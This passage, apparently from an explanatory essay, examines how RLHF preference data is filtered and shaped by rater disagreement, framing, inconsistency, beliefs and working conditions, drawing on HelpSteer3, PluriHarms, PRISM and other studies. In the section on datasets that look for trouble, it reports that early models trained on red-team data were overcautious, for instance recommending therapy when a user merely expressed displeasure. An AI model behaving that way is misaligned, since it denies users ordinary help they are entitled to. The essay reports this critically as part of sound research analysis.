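Suppose five annotators compare two answers and give ratings of 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3, where positive ratings favor the second answer. The average is zero, or no overall preference, but the rule keeps only the three closest ratings. These are 2, 2 and 1, which average 1.67 and round to 2, so the reward model learns that the second answer is clearly better. Dropping the other two ratings removes noise if those annotators were careless, but it removes the most useful ratings in the set if they noticed that the second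 answer would insult readers in their own country.

Pairs that round to zero stay in the published dataset, but Wang and colleagues didn't train their reward models on them. Similarly, Meta's developers trained Llama 3 in 2024 on pairs in which annotators had rated one answer "better" or "significantly better", and discarded pairs of similar answers. Dropping close calls saves effort because they are weak evidence about which answer is better, but they do show that the two answers are worth about the same. Decisions near the borderline, like those of the doctor who treats possible heart attacks, are the ones that reveal how people trade one consideration against another.

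Wang and colleagues report very high agreement between annotators (0.89, where 1 is perfect), which they attribute partly to their filters. Removing the ratings that disagree most raises agreement whether or not those ratings were mistaken, so the figure is weak evidence that the remaining ratings are right.

### When everyone leans the same way

Filtering by agreement works if mistakes are scattered. But in a framing experiment, the wording pushes most people in the same direction, so the filter makes the wording's effect look stronger. This would have happened if a dataset designer had divided the 1981 students into random groups of three and kept only the groups that were unanimous about the disease programmes.

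| Wording | All students choosing the sure programme | Groups that agree | Agreeing groups choosing the sure programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% | 40% | 94% |
| Deaths | 22% | 49% | 2% |

If the designer keeps only unanimous groups of three, the log-odds triple, and with β = 1 the gap between the two wordings grows from 2.2 units of reward to 6.6. This discards more than half of the groups and turns a strong framing effect into two nearly unanimous and opposite verdicts. The HelpSteer3 rule is less strict, but it also favours whichever answer the situation makes most common.

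Each common step in curation amounts to a decision about which choices count, although developers usually describe it as quality control.

| Step | What it does to people's choices |
|---|---|
| Screening out raters who fail a test | Discards everything those people chose |
| Dropping ratings far from the rest | Discards choices that few people made |
| Dropping pairs that divide people | Discards everyone's choices in that situation |
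| Leaving out ties | Discards close calls |
| Removing unsafe prompts | Prevents people from choosing at all |
| Relabelling with AI judges | Replaces a choice with a prediction |

These steps nearly all give a choice either full weight or none. None of them estimates how far the situation shifted people's answers.

### Datasets that look for trouble

Other datasets deliberately collect unusual cases. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic gathered one set of ordinary requests and another in which people tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour. Many early models trained on this data overreacted to anything remotely sensitive, for example by recommending therapy if a user expressed any displeasure.

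The raters may have judged the hostile conversations well. A cautious answer can be right when someone is trying to extract something dangerous but wrong when someone is complaining about their day. The models had applied judgements from contrived situations to ordinary ones. The researchers partly solved the problem by increasing the share of ordinary requests in the final stage of training, which reduced the influence of the hostile ones without changing any rater's choice.

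*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), a later audit of the same dataset, found poor-quality data and flaws in its concept of harm, and linked these problems to models that treated demographic groups differently. Designers who collect difficult cases therefore also have to decide what they are asking people to judge.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) looked for the kind of disagreement that the HelpSteer3 filters remove. They started with 5,692 prompts on risky subjects and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from harmless to plainly harmful. They selected 150 of the resulting prompts, aiming to take 64% from the middle three levels of harm and 2% from the two extremes. One hundred people rated how harmful every prompt was, on a scale from 0 for a question about the weather in Seattle to 100 for a request for help trafficking children.

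Raters disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the range. Li and colleagues treat this disagreement as information about people's values. Raters with more experience of online abuse, for instance, tended to give higher harm scores. But raters' backgrounds and psychological traits explained only 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits, while the content of the prompts explained 27%. Much of the remaining variation could reflect personal values that the questionnaires missed, or it could be noise. One way to find out is to check whether raters give the same prompt the same score a second time.

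### One greeting, three scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such inconsistencies in PluriHarms and in PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated the answers they received in live conversations with AI models. One PRISM participant said hello to a model three times, got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" each time, and scored the replies 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which a person's scores for the same answer from the same model differed by at least 15 points. They sorted these cases into four types and proposed a different treatment for each.

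| Type | Example | Cases | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
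| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing with a user's political opinion, scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training, and allow for differences between people |

A rater could sincerely give the reply about Kanye West either score, because it could seem balanced on one day and evasive on another. A score of 47 out of 100 for a repeated question is harder to explain, and most likely the rater hadn't read it.

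Nobody rated the same PluriHarms prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts with similar meanings. They judged three pairs to be the same request in different words. When one person rated both prompts in one of these pairs, the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded version.

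In four other pairs, the researchers judged one prompt clearly worse than the other. Raters scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher 7.9% of the time. In the most extreme example, a rater gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a much more graphic version. These raters had passed attention checks, but passing such a check only shows that a rater noticed one obvious thing. They may still have been careless or uncertain about everything else.

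Ghafouri and colleagues also gave each rater an inconsistency score. The less consistent half rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. By the paper's headline figure, removing the inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If that is right, a developer who removes inconsistent raters to improve quality will also make the chatbot stricter. Demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so screening raters by background wouldn't help to find the inconsistent ones.

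### How much of the inconsistency is real?

The prompts in the three "equivalent" pairs are similar but not identical, and the pairs gave very different results. Large gaps between scores occurred 24% of the time for the reactor prompts, 22% for two questions about finding weaknesses in software, and 5% for two about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. One reactor prompt mentions ignoring alarms, while the other asks how to maximise power output, which a rater could reasonably consider closer to an engineering question.

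The software questions averaged 48 and 49, so people's large individual changes mostly cancelled out, and collecting more ratings would give a reliable average. The reactor prompts have a different problem. They averaged 80 and 65, so more ratings would only make a learner more confident that one prompt is worse than the other.

The four types depend partly on the researchers' opinion of the content. They called a case a non-attitude if they couldn't think of a plausible preference behind it, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries were non-attitudes. The participant who rated the greeting 50 may have meant "no opinion" and had no other way to say so. Ghafouri and colleagues also classified only cases in which people had contradicted themselves. The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of those cases, and we can't infer from this what share of all ratings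 are non-attitudes.

A more serious problem with the 13-point difference is that the inconsistency score measures how much a person's scores vary across different prompts on one theme, compared with a random selection of prompts. It doesn't measure whether people change their answers to the same question.

Suppose Ida gives 90 to every prompt about child safety, because she thinks the whole subject is dangerous, and low scores to most other subjects. Jonas gives 15 to a worried parent's question about child safety and 95 to a predator's. Ida's consistency score is high and Jonas's is low, although only he paid attention to who was asking. Removing people like Jonas would teach a chatbot to refuse worried parents. If many of the "consistent" raters were like Ida, that would also explain why they found the prompts more harmful on average.

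The 18.6% figure should also be interpreted cautiously. It comes from simulated panels of five raters and seems to add two results together. In the paper's appendix, panels drawn only from the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels drawn only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Li and colleagues also deliberately chose borderline prompts, so removing any half of the raters would probably change some verdicts.

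Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether filtering or weighting ratings in this way produces better reward models, but their examples show that some recorded ratings can't be stable preferences. A developer who wants to act on this should measure inconsistency by repeating questions rather than by how much people's scores vary within a theme.

### What raters are told to ignore

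Preference datasets have problems besides inconsistent raters. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF combines survey research with content moderation. Developers choose the raters, tell them in advance what counts as good behaviour, and filter out or merge their disagreements. The results then help to decide what a chatbot may say. D'Alonzo and colleagues find that this process falls short of the standards of survey research, including those for checking that questions measure what they are supposed to and for identifying which population the raters represent. After reading OpenAI's public documents since 2017, they also conclude that developers disclose too little for outsiders to judge whose values a model reflects.

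Instructions can make a rating entirely independent of the rater's values. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) tells raters to ignore safety and moral responsibility when they score how helpful an answer is. A rater who thinks nobody should explain how to pick a neighbour's lock must still give a clear explanation a high score. A learner would be badly mistaken to treat this score as approval, but it could use the score as a judgement of clarity and completeness, which is what the developers asked for.

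Scoring helpfulness and harm separately avoids some confusion about what "good" means. But if raters never weigh one against the other, their scores can't show how they would balance the two, so the developers have to decide that themselves.

For *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), researchers paid online workers one cent per comparison to decide which answer better fitted the "preference vector" (0.7071, 0.7071), meaning equal weight on helpfulness and on a suitable length. They used these judgments to evaluate a method, not to train a model. Because the researchers chose the weighting, the judgments show, at best, how well people can apply somebody else's preferences, and the low pay may make them unreliable even for that.

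### What raters think the machine can do

People's ratings can also depend on what they believe about the system they are training. Suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland, and two raters both want the passengers to arrive quickly and safely. The rater who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road, and the rater who expects it to swerve will prefer the inland one.

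*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* tested this idea with videos of a simulated car. Some participants first watched the car obey the rules and overtake safely, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the rest watched neither. All of them then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving did.

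The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each of these two groups, the person who had seen the crash would be the more cautious one about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched no introductory video.

The researchers also filtered the data heavily. Only 146 of 259 participants passed the quality checks, which required them to prefer obviously better driving with extreme confidence. The analysis then used only extremely confident answers. The researchers reasoned that unconfident answers on such platforms often come from people who are rushing, but the filter would also remove answers from careful people who found a comparison difficult. The experiment therefore shows that beliefs can affect confident answers, but it doesn't show how they affect close calls, where they might matter more.

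The raters who had seen the crash had reason to be cautious, because they had learned something about the car from it, although the researchers had chosen what to show them. A learner that discounted their caution as a distortion would miss that they had judged a less capable car. To account for this, the learner needs a record of what they had seen. In a related simulation, training usually worked best when raters had an accurate idea of how often the system would make mistakes. For a flawless system, labels from raters with accurate beliefs led to an average score of 7.9, compared with 3.5 when raters expected half of its moves to be random. The paper recommends showing raters representative examples of what the system currently does.

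### Tired raters and shared conditions

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that working conditions may affect ratings too. The same company may employ people to compare chatbot answers and to review violent or abusive material, and people under strain might begin to prefer different answers, such as more emotionally intense ones. The paper presents this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and no data have been collected yet.

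Suppose annotators prefer a measured reply to an effusively comforting one 60% of the time when rested, but only 40% of the time after a morning of disturbing material. If they give three-quarters of their labels after such a morning, the measured reply will win only 45% of comparisons. A reward model trained on these labels will favour the comforting reply, and collecting ten times as many labels under the same conditions won't change that.

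Raters who work under the same conditions may also make correlated errors, which makes their labels less informative than the same number of independent labels. With a correlation of 0.01 between any two labels, 1,000 labels provide about as much information as 91 independent ones.

In HelpSteer3, the company managing the annotators may have affected their ratings. Annotators for general, scientific and programming questions worked under one contractor and usually showed a clear preference. A second contractor managed the annotators for questions in languages other than English, whose ratings clustered near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first contractor may have trained its annotators, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgements. The prompts also differed, so the cause isn't certain. But a learner that used the same β for both groups might mistake the effect of training for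 strong preferences.

### Is labelling itself a contrived situation?

Labelling is a contrived situation for people who do it only occasionally, because a dataset designer has deliberately set it up. Annotators compare two answers to someone else's question, often have to choose one even if both are fine, and won't use either answer themselves.

Comparing answers is a contrived task, but it becomes routine for someone who has done it full-time for a year. The subject of a particular question may still be unfamiliar to them, such as a dying parent or bankruptcy. Discounting every contrived choice would mean discounting nearly all the human data in RLHF, without helping a learner decide which parts to trust.

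Developers could make preference datasets less contrived by asking people to compare answers to a question they had recently needed to ask. PRISM partly does this, since its participants rated answers in their own conversations. Transport researchers have a similar problem when they ask people to choose between imaginary journeys. *Evaluating Electric Micro-Mobility Related Mode Choice Stated Preferences* (2025) first asked each person to recall their most recent trip of between 3 and 30 kilometres, and then based the imaginary choices on that trip.

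Using people's own questions would make the choice more realistic but would cover some topics poorly. Few people will have recently asked about an epidemic or a reactor, and some who have asked about suicide won't want to discuss it with a researcher. A learner that has to handle such cases will still have to rely partly on contrived questions.

### What a dataset would have to record

The simplest addition is to ask raters some questions twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

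They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, enough to catch many of those who answer at random but too few to give each rater a precise weight. Someone who agrees with their earlier choice 82% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 65% to nearly 100% over 20 repeats. Pooling repeats across raters gives more precise estimates. With 250 repeated comparisons of ordinary answers and 250 involving unusual dilemmas, a learner could measure the agreement rate for each kind to within about 6 percentage points.

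Suppose people repeat their choice 82% of the time for ordinary questions and 68% for unusual ones. By the same calculation as for the kidney patients, they pick the answer they favour 90% of the time for ordinary questions and 80% for unusual ones. If the difference in value between the answers is the same for both kinds of question, β for the unusual questions should be about 63% of its level for the ordinary ones. To check whether the differences are the same, the learner would need some comparisons with a known difference in value, like the canteen's paid price test.

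Repeating a question can't detect a distortion that is the same each time, such as the effect of the lives-saved wording. To detect it, the designers would have to write a second version of some questions and assign the versions at random. This requires no extra ratings if each person sees only one version. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that a skilled writer could produce 1,000 pairs in two to four hours. That seems optimistic, given how much trouble they had with three "equivalent" pairs.

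The order of the answers is easier to handle. If designers randomise it and the first answer wins 55% of the time, position adds about 0.2 to that answer's log-odds, which the learner can subtract. Hardly anyone would argue that people value an answer for coming first. In HelpSteer3 the average rating was almost exactly zero, so position seems to have had little overall effect there.

A "no preference" option would help separate non-attitudes and real ties from mild preferences. Without one, the HelpSteer3 rule turns ratings of 1, 1 and −1 into a tie, although all three people said they preferred one of the answers. Three people who had no preference and picked at random could produce the same ratings. However, lazy raters can use the option to avoid comparing the answers. In a pilot for *Form + Function* (2019), a study of product design, some online participants rushed through the survey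 by repeatedly selecting "no choice". Dataset designers could detect this by including a few pairs in which one answer is obviously better.

The dataset should also keep the individual ratings that its designers removed, with the reason for each removal. In the earlier example, someone who later suspected that the ratings of −2 and −3 reflected local knowledge could then restore them. The dataset should include the instructions and anything raters learned about the model beforehand. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that existing datasets often include timestamps and sometimes identify raters by number, but usually lack information about workload, breaks and what raters had looked at earlier. Publishing all of that could expose individual workers, so a developer might release only summaries or let an outside auditor examine the details.

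Even a complete record of a labelling task can't show whether people would make the same choice outside it. To find out, developers would need to test some of the questions in ordinary life. They could ask people to choose between two answers to a problem they actually have, let them act on either one, and ask a month later which they had used and whether they were glad they did.
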